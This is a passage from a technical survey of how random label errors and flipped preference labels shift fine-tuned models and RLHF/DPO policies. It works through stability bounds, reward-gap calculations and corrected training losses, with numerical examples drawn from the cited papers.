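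A sharper calculation uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which also adds up across tokens but is smaller for small changes. A logit change of at most δ gives a divergence of at most δ²/2 per token. Pinsker's inequality, which bounds total variation by the square root of half the divergence, then limits the change over T tokens to

δ√T / 2.

For eleven tokens, this bound is 0.33, compared with 1.10 for the simple sum. It reaches 1 at 100 tokens, so with these constants there is still no guarantee for an ordinary paragraph. Keeping a 500-token response within a total variation distance of 0.1 would require a noise rate of about 0.2% under this bound, or about 0.01% under the simple sum.

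### Uniform stability

The strong-convexity argument compares exact minimums, but fine-tuning usually stops after a few passes through the data. Uniform stability, which Bousquet and Elisseeff introduced in 2002, applies to the training procedure itself. A procedure A has uniform stability s if, for any two datasets S and S′ of n examples that differ in only one, and for any test example z,

E[ℓ(A(S); z) − ℓ(A(S′); z)] ≤ s.

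The expectation is over the randomness of training, such as the order of the examples. Statisticians mostly use the definition to show that a model will perform about as well on new data as on its training data. It also limits the effect of noise. Replacing k examples in a clean dataset is equivalent to making k single replacements in a row, so the loss on any test example changes by at most ks on average.

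Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, calculated s for stochastic gradient descent, which updates the parameters after each randomly chosen example. Write α_t for the size of step t. If the loss is convex in the parameters and the steps are not too large,

s ≤ (2G²/n) · Σα_t.

The proof compares two training runs, one on each dataset, with the same starting point and the same random choices. In most steps, both runs draw the same example, and if the loss is convex, the distance between their parameters does not grow. With probability 1/n, a step draws the example that differs, and the distance grows by at most 2α_t G. The expected final distance is therefore at most (2G/n) · Σα_t, and the loss changes by at most G times that distance.

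With n = 10,000, G = 1 and step sizes that add up to 1, each replaced example changes the loss on any test example by at most 0.0002 on average, so replacing 500 examples changes it by at most 0.1. If the loss is the negative log-probability of an answer, a change of at most 0.1 multiplies the probability of that answer by between about 0.90 and 1.11. The bound applies to whole answers, but length is still a problem because G must then cover the gradient of the entire answer's log-probability, which tends to grow as answers get longer.

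With the same 5% noise rate, the parameters in this example move by at most 0.1 on average, compared with 1 in the strongly convex example. The bound here is 2Gε · Σα_t and the strongly convex bound is 2Gε/γ, so the sum of the step sizes replaces 1/γ. Stopping when the step sizes add up to 1 gives the same bound as γ = 1. Hardt and colleagues show that if the loss is also strongly convex, s is at most 2G²/(γn) however long training continues.

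Without convexity, two runs can move apart even when they draw the same example. Let H be the smoothness of the loss, the most that its gradient can change per unit of movement in the parameters. Each step can then multiply the distance between the runs by up to 1 + α_t H. Hardt and colleagues limit this growth by using steps that shrink over time, with α_t ≤ c/t. The runs are identical until one of them draws the changed example, which usually takes many steps, and by then the steps are small. For a loss between 0 and 1, the result after T steps is

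s ≤ (1 + 1/(Hc)) / (n − 1) · (2cG²)^(1/(Hc+1)) · T^(Hc/(Hc+1)).

For 10,000 examples and 10,000 steps, with G = 1, H = 10 and c = 0.1, this gives 0.009 per replaced example. For 500 replacements the bound is 4.5, which is useless for a loss that cannot exceed 1. With a convex loss and the same step sizes, the bound for 500 replacements would be 0.098. The non-convex proof gives a weak bound here because 5% of the examples have changed, so a run draws one of them after about 20 steps on average, while the steps are still large.

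### Bounds designed for fine-tuning

None of these results depends on the fact that fine-tuning starts from a trained model. Fu, So and Collier (2023), in *A Stability Analysis of Fine-Tuning a Pre-Trained Model*, use it to justify a simplification. Fine-tuned weights usually stay close to the pre-trained ones, so they approximate the loss near its minimum by a quadratic function. They then bound the average distance between a model trained on all n examples and one trained with a single example removed:

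E‖θ − θ₋ᵢ‖ ≤ √(2GD/H) / (n · ((1 − μ/H)^(−1/4) − 1)).

Here θ₋ᵢ is the model trained without example i, D is the distance from the pre-trained weights to the minimum, and μ is the lowest curvature of the loss at that minimum. The bound falls as n grows or D shrinks. This fits the intuition that a model with less to learn should depend less on any one example.

The assumptions are strong, though. The curvature μ must be positive in every direction, but a network with more parameters than its data can determine has directions in which the training loss does not change. As μ approaches 0, the bound grows without limit. Fu and colleagues also assume that the final model has zero loss on every example, so it must have fitted any errors in the data. Even when the assumptions hold, the bound is weaker than the one from the simpler strong convexity argument. For G = 1, H = 10, D = 1, μ = 0.1 and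 n = 10,000, it limits the effect of removing one example to 0.018, whereas 2G/(γn) with γ = 0.1 limits the effect of replacing one to 0.002.

Fu and colleagues' second theorem covers head tuning, in which developers freeze the pre-trained network and train only a linear classifier on its output. If a linear classifier can separate the classes perfectly, its weights keep growing as training continues, so they compare only the directions of the weights. Their bound on the effect of removing one example has two parts. One is proportional to log log t / log t after t steps, and falls by only about a third between a thousand steps and a million. The other is proportional to 1/√n and is smaller when the margin between the classes is wide.

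This 1/√n rate is too slow when a fixed fraction ε of the examples is noisy, because the effects of εn examples then add up to order ε√n, which grows with the dataset. A corollary improves the rate to 1/n, so the total no longer grows. Both versions need data that a linear classifier can separate, and label errors can easily prevent that, since two copies of the same prompt with opposite labels are enough to make separation impossible.

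The head-tuning theorem of Fu and colleagues predicts that longer training makes a model more stable, whereas the convex bound of Hardt and colleagues gets worse with every step. The results differ because Hardt and colleagues track how two runs separate from a common starting point, while Fu and colleagues measure how close each run has come to its own final direction. The two final directions are close together if the margin is wide. Neither bound shows that the actual change in a model rises or falls with training time.

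Fu and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a 2019 text encoder, on 11 classification tasks, repeating each run ten times with different random seeds. The standard deviation of the scores averaged 2.61 points. Further training on the unlabelled task text, meant to bring the starting weights closer to the final ones, reduced this average to 2.17, although the standard deviation rose on three tasks. This modestly supports the role of D, but most of these tests measured variation between random seeds, not the effect of wrong labels.

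### Generalization bounds for noisy labels

Another group of theorems, called PAC-Bayes bounds after "probably approximately correct" learning, limits the loss of a fine-tuned model on new data. These bounds rest on the idea that a model should generalize well if small random changes to its weights barely affect its loss. The bound is smaller when a probability distribution of weights around the fine-tuned model is closer to one around the pre-trained model.

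Ju, Li and Zhang (2022), in *Robust Fine-Tuning of Deep Neural Networks with Hessian-based Generalization Guarantees*, choose the shape of the clouds using the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the loss curves in each direction. For a loss of at most C, the main term of their bound on the gap between training loss and loss on new data is

Σᵢ √(C · max vᵢᵀHᵢ⁺vᵢ / n).

The sum is over layers, and the maximum is over examples. The vector vᵢ is the change in layer i from its pre-trained weights, and Hᵢ⁺ is the Hessian for that layer with negative curvature removed. Moving the weights adds a lot to the bound in directions where the loss curves sharply upward and nothing where the loss is flat.

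The theorems for noisy labels assume that each label flips independently, with probabilities that depend only on the correct class, and that training uses a corrected loss that cancels the effect of the flips on average. Noise then multiplies the main term of the bound by a factor that depends on the flip probabilities. For two classes and a flip rate of ε in both directions, the factor is 1/√(1 − 2ε), or about 1.12 at 10% noise and 2.24 at 40%. At 50%, where the labels carry no information, the factor is infinite.

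The calculated bounds are far tighter than those from earlier theorems but still loose. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, six earlier bounds ranged from about 1.6 million to 2 × 10⁶⁹, and the new bound was 2.26. For the language model BERT-Base, the new bound was 3.83 on a paraphrase task and 9.71 on a sentiment task. Both tasks have two classes, and a classifier that gives each class a probability of one half has a log loss of 0.69. The bounds therefore do not rule out a model that does worse than guessing. They may be more useful for comparisons, since Ju and colleagues found that the Hessian measure tracked the observed gap across seven fine-tuning methods.

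A low loss on new data, like a high test score, also does not prove that noise left the policy unchanged.

The accompanying experiments give some evidence about staying near the pre-trained weights. Ju and colleagues fine-tuned image classifiers on six datasets labelled by programs, with 35% to 63% of the labels wrong. They combined the corrected loss with a limit on how far each layer could move. The limit alone came within about one percentage point of the full method's accuracy on every dataset, while the corrected loss alone fell 1 to 7 points short. The theorem requires label errors to be independent of the input, and errors from labelling programs may not be, so this result is evidence for the method rather than for the theorem.

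### How well the assumptions hold

The loss of a neural network cannot be strongly convex over all its parameters, because swapping interchangeable units turns one minimum into another, and a strongly convex function has only one. Fine-tuning runs start from the same pre-trained weights, so they are less likely to end up in distant copies of the same solution. However, a guarantee requires knowing the curvature throughout the region that training might reach.

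The constants G, M and H are another obstacle because they are worst-case values over all relevant parameters and examples. Testing a sample can show that a constant is at least a certain size, but not that it is small enough. Researchers can measure how models respond to individual examples near a particular solution, but this gives estimates rather than bounds.

Developers can limit gradients by clipping, which shortens any gradient longer than a chosen length. Hardt and colleagues note that this gives a value for G directly. But most developers clip the average gradient of a batch rather than each example's gradient. At a noise rate of 5%, about 96% of 64-example batches contain at least one error, so almost every clipped step could differ between the clean and noisy runs. Clipping each example's gradient before averaging keeps the factor of ε but takes more computation.

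Language-model training also uses more complicated updates than plain stochastic gradient descent. Many optimizers use momentum, a running average of past gradients, so an error keeps affecting later steps. *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* (2026) addresses momentum, but a result for momentum does not necessarily cover other common changes, such as rescaling each parameter's step separately.

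Training only a single linear layer on top of a frozen network avoids most of these problems. The log loss is convex in the layer's weights, and adding a penalty of (γ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖², where θ₀ is the starting weights and the developer chooses γ, makes it strongly convex. If the features entering the layer have a length of at most 1, then G is at most √2, and each logit changes by at most the distance that the weights move. Every constant is then known, so the developer can calculate the bound. With 5% of the examples replaced, limiting the change in one token's distribution to 0.1 requires a γ of about 0.7. But a penalty this strong also keeps each logit within about 2 of its pre-trained value, whatever the data contain.

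### Why staying close to the pre-trained model helps

Without convexity, the bound depends heavily on how far training goes. For a noise rate ε, following the distance between the two runs step by step gives an expected distance of at most

(2Gε/H) · (e^(H · Σα_t) − 1).

A cruder bound of 2G · Σα_t holds for any data, because no step is longer than α_t G, so neither run can move farther than G · Σα_t. The table gives the limits on parameter distance for G = 1, H = 10 and ε = 0.05.

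| Sum of step sizes | Convex loss | Smooth non-convex loss | Step length alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0010 | 0.0011 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.017 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 220 | 2 |

When the step sizes add up to 0.01, convexity makes almost no difference, because the updates are too small in total to amplify the gap between the runs much. When they add up to 1, the non-convex bound is worse than the one that ignores the data. Using fewer steps or a smaller learning rate reduces the sum. Only the sum matters in these formulas, so halving the learning rate and doubling the number of steps leaves every bound in the table unchanged.

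Short training also keeps the weights in a smaller region. The constants in the theorems need to hold only in that region, so they can be smaller. A quadratic approximation to the loss is more accurate there too.

A penalty for leaving the pre-trained weights works by adding curvature to the loss. If the loss has curvature of at least −ρ in every direction, adding a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖² with λ greater than ρ makes the total strongly convex, with γ = λ − ρ. Hardt and colleagues prove a related result for weight decay, which pulls the weights toward zero. Decay at rate λ replaces H with H − λ in their bounds, and once λ exceeds H, each shared step brings the two runs closer together. Pulling toward the pre-trained weights has the same effect on the distance between the runs, since both are pulled toward the same point. The KL penalty in preference training restricts the policy's outputs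 instead of its weights, and leads to a separate bound based on errors in the reward.

All these restrictions also limit learning from clean data. With a convex loss and a penalty of weight γ, the best parameters lie within G/γ of the pre-trained ones, and replacing a share ε of the data moves them by at most 2Gε/γ, which is 2ε times the first limit. The same ratio holds for early stopping with a convex loss, where the two limits are G · Σα_t and 2Gε · Σα_t. At a noise rate of 5%, errors could therefore move the parameters by up to a tenth of the maximum distance from the pre-trained ones, and neither a stronger penalty nor shorter training reduces that fraction.

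## How flipped preferences change the reward and the policy

A flipped label changes the rewards that best fit the data, and training then adjusts the policy to the changed rewards. The KL penalty limits the effect of the second step, but nothing in standard preference training sets a similar limit on the first.

### From labels to rewards

Preference training usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, in which the probability that annotators prefer response A to response B depends only on the difference in reward:

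p = σ(r(A) − r(B)).

Solving for the rewards gives the gap that matches an observed probability:

r(A) − r(B) = log(p / (1 − p)).

If 90 of 100 annotators prefer A, the reward gap is log 9, or 2.20, and flipping one of their labels reduces it to 2.09. If 99 of 100 prefer A, one flip reduces the gap from 4.60 to 3.89, a drop more than six times as large.

Random flips at rate ε turn the probability p into

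(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = p + ε(1 − 2p).

The table shows the effect of ε = 0.1.

| Clean probability | Clean reward gap | Probability after flips | Reward gap after flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 0.82 | 1.52 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.892 | 2.11 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 0.899 | 2.19 |

The noisy probability cannot exceed 0.9, however strong the true preference is, so the reward gap cannot exceed 2.20. A reward model trained on these labels can hardly distinguish a response that is clearly better from one that is almost always better. Loss functions that correct for flips can restore the gaps if the developer knows the flip rate ε.

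*Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a corrupted comparison as a shift added to the reward gap. If p is the probability that the better response is preferred before any labels are flipped, a 10% flip rate shifts the gap by −0.68 at p = 0.9 and by −2.48 at p = 0.99. The same rate of label errors therefore distorts the rewards more when the preference is stronger.

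When annotators compare two responses directly, the better one keeps the higher reward as long as the flip rate ε is below one half, because flips multiply the distance between p and 1/2 by 1 − 2ε. The order can change when annotators compare two responses only through other responses. Suppose A beats C with probability 0.99, B beats D with probability 0.9, D beats C with probability 0.9, and annotators compare no other pairs. On clean data, A's reward is 4.60 above C's and B's is 4.39 above C's, so A ranks first. With 10% flips, A's reward is only 2.11 above C's, while B's is 3.03 above it. B now ranks first because the flips shrink the one large gap between A and C more than the two smaller gaps that separate B from C.

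This reversal cannot happen if annotators compare every pair equally often and training includes a small penalty on large rewards. The rewards then rank responses by their average win rate, a result that *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) takes from earlier work and extends. Flips pull every average win rate toward 1/2 by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same.

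### From rewards to the policy

Reinforcement learning then maximizes the average reward minus the KL penalty. If the policy can be any distribution over responses, the solution, which Chen and colleagues also give, is

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Any other policy falls short of the maximum by β times its KL divergence from this one, so the solution is unique.

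Now suppose that noise changes every reward by at most Δ. Each term exp(r/β) then changes by a factor between e^(−Δ/β) and e^(Δ/β). Z(x) is a weighted sum of these terms, so it changes by a factor in the same range. The log-probability of a response equals log π_ref + r/β − log Z. The last two terms each move by at most Δ/β, so with π′ as the noisy policy,

|log π′(y | x) − log π(y | x)| ≤ 2Δ/β.

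The bound on total variation distance comes from the odds that a response belongs to some set. Z(x) cancels from these odds, so they change by a factor of at most e^(2Δ/β). A given factor moves a probability most when it carries it from below one half to the same distance above. This largest move gives the bound

total variation distance ≤ tanh(Δ/(2β)).

*Hyperbolic contractivity and the Hilbert metric on probability measures* (Cohen and Fausti, 2023) proves the general inequality behind this step and shows that it is sharp.

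The bound applies to whole responses of any length, so unlike the parameter bounds, it doesn't grow with the number of tokens. But Δ must cover every response the policy might write, including those that nobody compared.

For the pair with p = 0.9, 10% flips reduce the reward gap by 0.68. Only differences between rewards matter, so this is equivalent to an error of Δ = 0.34 in each reward, in opposite directions. With β = 1, the policy can change by at most tanh(0.17) ≈ 0.17. With β = 0.1, the limit is 0.94.

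How close the noise comes to this limit depends on the reference policy. If the reference policy gives A and B equal probability and β = 1, the noise lowers the probability of A from 90% to 82%. With β = 0.1, the rewards count ten times as much, and A has a probability above 99.9999% with or without the noise. But a reference policy rarely gives two long texts equal probability. If A contains ten extra tokens, each with a probability of 0.16, and the two responses are otherwise equally likely, B is about 90 million times as likely as A under the reference policy. With β = 0.1, A then has a probability of 97% with the clean rewards and 4% with the noisy ones.

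A larger β makes the policy less sensitive to flipped preferences, but the policy also learns less from clean ones. With equal reference probabilities and β = 5, clean preferences raise the probability of A from 50% to only 61%, although 90% of annotators prefer A. The flips reduce it to 58%.

Without a penalty, the policy puts all its probability on the response with the highest reward, and a tiny error in the reward can change which response that is. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) proves that the optimal policy jumps like this wherever two actions tie for the highest value. For example, a verifier may give a reward of 1 to both a short and a long correct solution. An error of 0.001 in favour of the long one makes the unpenalized policy choose it every time. With a penalty of β = 0.1, the same error raises the long solution's odds by about 1%.

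Xu also proves a bound for training that adds a bonus for entropy, or randomness in the policy, instead of a penalty for leaving a reference policy. In any state, the distribution over next actions changes by at most

Δ / (2α(1 − d)),

where α is the weight of the bonus and d is a discount factor below 1 that makes later rewards count less. With d = 0, this agrees with tanh(Δ/(2β)) for small errors. With d = 0.99 it is a hundred times larger, and it gives no limit at all when later rewards count in full. A lemma in *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF* (2024) has the same inverse dependence on the weight of the regularization, for decision problems that vary with a parameter.

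These results compare exact optimums, so they are not guarantees for a model whose training stops short of one.

### Why the two steps have no common constant

The reward gap log(p/(1 − p)) has slope 1/(p(1 − p)), which is about 11 at p = 0.9, 101 at 0.99 and 1,001 at 0.999. The slope grows without limit as p approaches 1, so the reward gap can magnify an error in p by any factor.

In the simplest case, this growth does not carry over to the policy. With two responses, equal reference probabilities and β = 1, the policy's probability of A equals p, so an error of 0.01 in p changes it by 0.01. With β below 1, the policy is most sensitive to errors at p = 1/2, where its slope is 1/β, and changes little when one response is strongly preferred. If β = 0.1, one flipped label in 100 can reduce the probability of A from 50% to 40%.

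The cancellation fails if the reference policy strongly favours the response that annotators dislike. Suppose it favours response B over response A by 99 to 1, and 99 of 100 annotators prefer A. With β = 1, the trained policy gives each response a probability of 50%. Flipping one label reduces the probability of A to 33%, so a change of 0.01 in the preference probability changes the policy by 0.17. More extreme preferences and reference policies can make the ratio between these changes arbitrarily large, so no single Lipschitz constant bounds the effect of labels on the policy in every case.

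A constant does exist if preferences stay away from 0 and 1. When p remains between c and 1 − c and moves by η, a policy over two responses moves by at most

η / (4βc(1 − c)).

With β = 1, this is 2.8η for c = 0.1 and 25η for c = 0.01.

### Strong preferences and indirect comparisons

A third response creates the same problem even when the reference policy assigns all responses equal probability. Suppose A beats C in 99 of 100 comparisons and B beats C in 98 of 100, but nobody compares A with B. The Bradley–Terry model then gives A a 0.67 probability of beating B. Flipping one of A's wins over C lowers this probability to 0.50.

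Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, study this effect in general. Write p_AC for the probability that A beats C, and p_CB for the probability that C beats B. The probability that A beats B is then

p_AB = 1 / (1 + (1 − p_AC)(1 − p_CB) / (p_AC · p_CB)).

Let p_AB be the probability that a model prefers response A to response B. When p_AC is close to 0 or 1, p_AB can be arbitrarily sensitive to it. At p_AC = 0.99 and p_CB = 0.02, a small change in p_AC produces a change about 22 times as large in p_AB. This has been proved for any model in which the preference probability is a smooth, symmetric, increasing function of the difference in scores, so replacing the logistic function with a similar curve does not remove the sensitivity.

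In the paper's worked example, two models learn slightly different values of p_AC from the same data, 0.9999 and 0.9801, but agree that p_CB = 0.02. The formula then gives p_AB = 0.995 for the first model and 0.50 for the second (the paper prints 0.96 for the first, which does not match its formula). With β = 1 and equal reference probabilities, a policy trained on the first reward model would almost always answer A, while one trained on the second would answer A and B about equally often.

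Most combinations of preferences are much less sensitive. Xu and Kankanhalli calculate that p_AB changes more than twice as fast as p_AC in about 7% of the square of all possible values of p_AC and p_CB, and more than ten times as fast in about 0.3%. But real preferences are not spread evenly over that square. Comparisons between a safe answer and a dangerous one, for example, should fall near its edges, and developers most want dependable results for those comparisons.

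Xu and Kankanhalli conclude that developers must either accept this sensitivity or model strong preferences as weaker than they are. They also suggest asking annotators to rank three or more responses, because the sensitive region is smaller for the probabilities of whole rankings. Rankings cost more to collect. A ranking's probability also combines several choices, so a smaller region does not by itself show that the rewards are more stable.

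They built synthetic datasets of questions about dogs, cats and birds to test whether a trained language model shows the effect. In each dataset, the first animal was labeled as preferred in 99% of the examples comparing it with the second. The second was labeled as preferred to the third in 0 to 100% of the examples comparing those two, varied across datasets in steps of five percentage points. No example compared the first with the third. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a 2024 model, on each dataset with DPO, using three random seeds, then asked it about each pair of interest 200 times.

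Small changes in the data sometimes moved a preference learned with DPO from near 0 to near 1, as the theory suggests, but some of the large changes occurred where the theory does not predict them. The Bradley–Terry formula predicts that most of the change in the untested pair occurs between the first two datasets. The predicted probability of preferring the first animal to the third is 0 when the second is never preferred to the third, and 0.84 when the second is preferred 5% of the time. Xu and Kankanhalli suggest that optimization difficulties and the model's existing biases explain the mismatch.

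The paper lists other limits. A language model trained on preferences is not itself a preference model, and the theory assumes a finite set of options. The theory also excludes people whose preferences form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, because no set of scores can represent such a cycle.

### Training on single labels

The calculations so far use preference probabilities, as if many people had judged each pair. Real datasets often contain one label per pair, so the observed probability is 0 or 1, and the reward gap that matches it is infinite. Flipping the label changes the gap from plus infinity to minus infinity.

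DPO has no finite solution for a pair of responses with only one preference label. Its loss is −log σ(m), where the margin m is β times the log-odds of the preferred response over the other, relative to the reference policy. This loss keeps falling as m grows. If the pair instead had 90 labels for A and 10 for B, the loss would be lowest at a margin of 2.20 in favor of A. The penalty weight β doesn't stop the margin from growing in the single-label case. In the formula for the optimal policy, β limits how far the policy changes for given rewards, but in DPO the policy defines its own rewards, which can grow without limit.

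In practice, training stops before the margin gets very far. If gradient descent could adjust the margin directly, starting from 0 and taking small steps that add up to t, the margin would satisfy

m + e^m = 1 + t.

The margin would reach 2.2 at t = 10, 4.6 at t = 100 and 6.9 at t = 1,000. With β = 0.1, a margin of 4.6 means training has changed the odds between the two responses by a factor of e^46. If the label is wrong, the whole change favours the worse response. Stopping at t = 10 rather than t = 1,000 reduces the change in log-odds by about two thirds, whether the label is correct or flipped.

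Flipped labels can gain influence as training continues, because the network also learns from other pairs. Each pair pulls on its margin m with strength σ(−m), which is 0.5 for every pair at the start, when m = 0. Suppose the network later learns a general rule that gives correctly labelled pairs a margin of 3. A similar pair with a flipped label then has a margin of −3 and pulls with strength 0.95, about 20 times the 0.05 of a correct pair. This is a reason to expect early stopping to help, although the accuracy DPO actually loses to flips has to be measured in experiments.

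Regularization can do the same job more predictably. Procaccia and colleagues analyse a reward model that gives each response its own score and adds (λ/2) Σ r(y)² to the loss, which guarantees a finite solution. The penalty also restores a single constant from labels to policy. Write g for the reward gap between the two responses in a comparison. Flipping its label adds exactly g to the loss, since

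−log σ(−g) = −log σ(g) + g.

Suppose that a share ε of the comparisons for one prompt have flipped labels and that the loss averages over those comparisons. The flips shift the gradient by at most √2 · ε, and the penalty gives the loss strong convexity λ. By the same argument as for other strongly convex losses, the list of rewards moves by at most √2 · ε/λ, and the gap between any two rewards by at most 2ε/λ. That is equivalent to Δ = ε/λ, so the policy satisfies

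total variation distance ≤ tanh(ε/(2λβ)) ≤ ε/(2λβ).

With λ = 0.1 and 1% of the labels flipped, the policy can change by at most 0.05 if β = 1 and at most 0.46 if β = 0.1. One flip also affects a strong preference much less. When 99 of 100 annotators prefer A, it now reduces the gap from 2.06 to about 2.00, instead of from 4.60 to 3.89.

The penalty also shrinks correct gaps. At p = 0.9 and λ = 0.1, the gap is about 1.54 instead of 2.20, nearly the same reduction that 10% random flips would cause. The bound is of little use when a prompt has only one label, because flipping that label makes ε = 1. It also does not apply directly to neural-network reward models, because their loss is not convex.

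### Near-duplicate responses

Preference data can also change the policy even when every label is correct. Suppose 55% of annotators always rank three responses A, B, C, another 35% always rank them B, C, A, and the remaining 10% always rank them C, A, B. A beats B with probability 0.65 and C with probability 0.55, an average of 0.60. B beats A with probability 0.35 and C with probability 0.90, an average of 0.625. A regularized reward model that sees every pair equally often ranks responses by these averages, so it gives B the highest reward even though most annotators prefer A to B.

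Adding a near-copy of B to the dataset raises the average for A to 0.617, because the copy is one more response that annotators usually rank below A. The average for B falls to 0.583, because annotators prefer B to its copy only half the time. Response A now has the highest reward, although no annotator has changed their mind and every label is accurate.

Procaccia and colleagues call a method robust to approximate clones if adding a response changes the rewards by an arbitrarily small amount, provided the response is similar enough to an existing one. They assume that the data reflect the true share of the population that prefers each response, and they prove that the standard regularized method fails this test. The failure in the example above requires annotators to differ. If they all shared the same Bradley–Terry scores, those scores would fit every pair, and with enough data and a negligible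 penalty, adding a copy would not change the rewards.

As a remedy, Procaccia and colleagues weight each response by the share of all possible responses that are closer to it than to any other in the dataset. A response and its near-copy then split roughly the weight that one had before. In their illustration, responses are points in a square, and three corners have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a point close to one of the heavier corners gives the two neighbours a combined weight of 0.42, and the other weights change only slightly. They prove that this method is robust to approximate clones, provided that annotators' true rewards change gradually as responses change.

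They also tried both methods on descriptions of Paris written by GPT-4o-mini, which played three types of annotator with different interests in food, art and romance. With the original data, the standard method gave descriptions about romance the highest average reward. After they added near-duplicates, it gave descriptions about art the highest average. The weighted method's averages hardly changed.

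This demonstration shows that the problem can occur, but Procaccia and colleagues make no claim about how often it does. Their theorems require enough comparisons of every pair, but in many datasets each response appears only once. Procaccia and colleagues suggest grouping similar responses to get more comparisons per group. The weights, like W1, depend on a chosen distance between texts.

The noise rate is a poor measure of how much a preference dataset changes when responses are added. Adding one response to a set of three raises the number of pairs from three to six, so half the comparisons in the new dataset are new. A guarantee based on the share of changed examples, ε, would have to hold for ε = 0.5, even though every new label is correct.

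## Corrected training losses and what they guarantee

If label flips are random and occur at a known rate, developers can change the training loss to cancel their effect on average. This restores the reward gaps that flips shrink, but it requires more data. When errors can follow any pattern, no loss can cancel their effect, and the available guarantees only put an upper limit on the damage.

### Cancelling random flips

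Natarajan and colleagues proposed the correction for classification in 2013, and Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, adapted it to preference training. Suppose each label flips independently with probability ε, where ε is below one half. Let ℓ_obs be the DPO loss on a pair as labelled, and ℓ_rev the loss on the same pair with the two responses swapped. The corrected loss is

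ℓ_corr = ((1 − ε) · ℓ_obs − ε · ℓ_rev) / (1 − 2ε).

With ε = 0.1, this is 1.125 times the observed loss minus 0.125 times the reversed loss.

To check that the flips cancel, write ℓ for the loss on the clean label and ℓ′ for the loss on the flipped one. With probability 1 − ε the data contain the clean label, and the numerator is (1 − ε)ℓ − εℓ′. With probability ε they contain the flipped label, and ℓ and ℓ′ trade places. The average is

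(1 − ε)[(1 − ε)ℓ − εℓ′] + ε[(1 − ε)ℓ′ − εℓ] = (1 − 2ε)ℓ.

The ℓ′ terms cancel, and dividing by 1 − 2ε leaves the clean loss. This calculation doesn't depend on the logistic form of the DPO loss, so Chowdhury and colleagues extend it to separate reward models and other preference losses.

The effect on the reward gap is easy to see when many annotators judge the same pair. Let q be the observed share of labels that favour response A. The average corrected loss gives A a weight of

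(q − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

and gives B the rest. If 90% of clean labels favour A, 10% flips reduce the observed share to 82%. The formula turns 0.82 back into 0.9, so the reward gap returns from 1.52 to its clean value of 2.20.

### The price in data

Dividing by 1 − 2ε also magnifies random variation. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the error in the trained parameters is at most a constant times

(1 / (1 − 2ε)) · √(d/n),

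where d is the number of trained parameters. To keep this bound the same, the dataset must grow by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε)², which is about 1.6 at a flip rate of 10% and 25 at 40%.

These factors compare two upper bounds, so they don't show how much data training needs. For a single pair, the exact number of noisy labels needed to match the precision of one clean label is the variance of the corrected share, q(1 − q) / (n(1 − 2ε)²), divided by the variance with clean labels, p(1 − p)/n. The table lists this number. No unbiased estimate from the same noisy labels has a lower variance than the corrected share.

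| Flip rate | Clean preference 50% | Clean preference 90% | Clean preference 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 | 2.6 | 15 |
| 20% | 2.8 | 5.9 | 46 |
| 40% | 25 | 68 | about 610 |

Label noise has a larger effect on pairs with a strong preference, because clean labels for these pairs hardly vary, while labels subject to random flips always do. The factor in the theorem is exact only for a pair whose clean labels are evenly split.

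The theorem also has conditions that full fine-tuning does not meet. The error bound shrinks to zero only for log-linear policies, in which training adjusts a linear layer on top of fixed features. For a full neural network, Chowdhury and colleagues' bound has an extra term that remains however much data the developer collects. Their limit on lost reward also requires the reference policy to produce responses that vary in every direction of the feature space, since the model can't learn about a feature from comparisons in which it never differs.

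Even for log-linear policies, the constant can be very large because it contains the inverse of the smallest slope of the logistic function over all margins the policy might reach. If β times the largest possible logit is 1, that inverse is about 57, and the data requirement contains its square, about 3,200. If the product is 2, the inverse is nearly 3,000. The theorem is more useful for showing how the requirement grows with ε than for choosing a dataset size.

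### Wrong flip rates and losses without a lower limit

Labels alone are not enough to determine the flip rate ε for a pair. If 82% of annotators choose A, the share without noise could be 90% with 10% of labels flipped, or 82% with none flipped. Chowdhury and colleagues treat ε as known in their proofs and suggest choosing it by cross-validation in practice.

An overestimate is more dangerous than an underestimate. Suppose the true rate is 0.1 but the developer assumes 0.2. The average corrected loss is then

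1.167ℓ − 0.167ℓ′.

The negative weight on the reversed loss no longer cancels, so a model can keep lowering its loss by making the reward gap larger. For the pair with a clean preference of 90%, the observed share is 0.82, and correcting it with an assumed rate of 0.2 gives (0.82 − 0.2)/0.6 = 1.03, which is not a possible probability. No finite reward gap minimizes the loss for this pair or any other with a clean preference above 87.5%. With an assumed rate of 0.05, the correction gives the 90% pair a share of 0.86 and a reward gap of 1.78, which is still an improvement on the uncorrected 1.52.

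Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, found that the unbiased correction did worse than ordinary DPO when it assumed flips that were not there. In simulations with no flips, its relative error was 0.445, compared with 0.162 for ordinary DPO.

A correct rate does not solve the problem when each pair has only one label. The reversed loss equals the observed loss plus the margin m, so the corrected loss simplifies to

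ℓ_corr = −log σ(m) − εm / (1 − 2ε).

As the margin m grows, the first term approaches zero and the second falls without limit. In ordinary DPO, the gradient with respect to the margin shrinks toward zero, but under the corrected loss its size stays at or above ε/(1 − 2ε) for both flipped and clean labels. Across many similar pairs, the gradients from flipped and clean labels balance, but a network that can fit each pair separately can increase every margin at once.

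Label smoothing avoids this by adding a penalty where the correction has a bonus. It gives the observed label a weight of 1 − ε and the reversed label a weight of ε:

ℓ_smooth = (1 − ε) · ℓ_obs + ε · ℓ_rev = −log σ(m) + εm.

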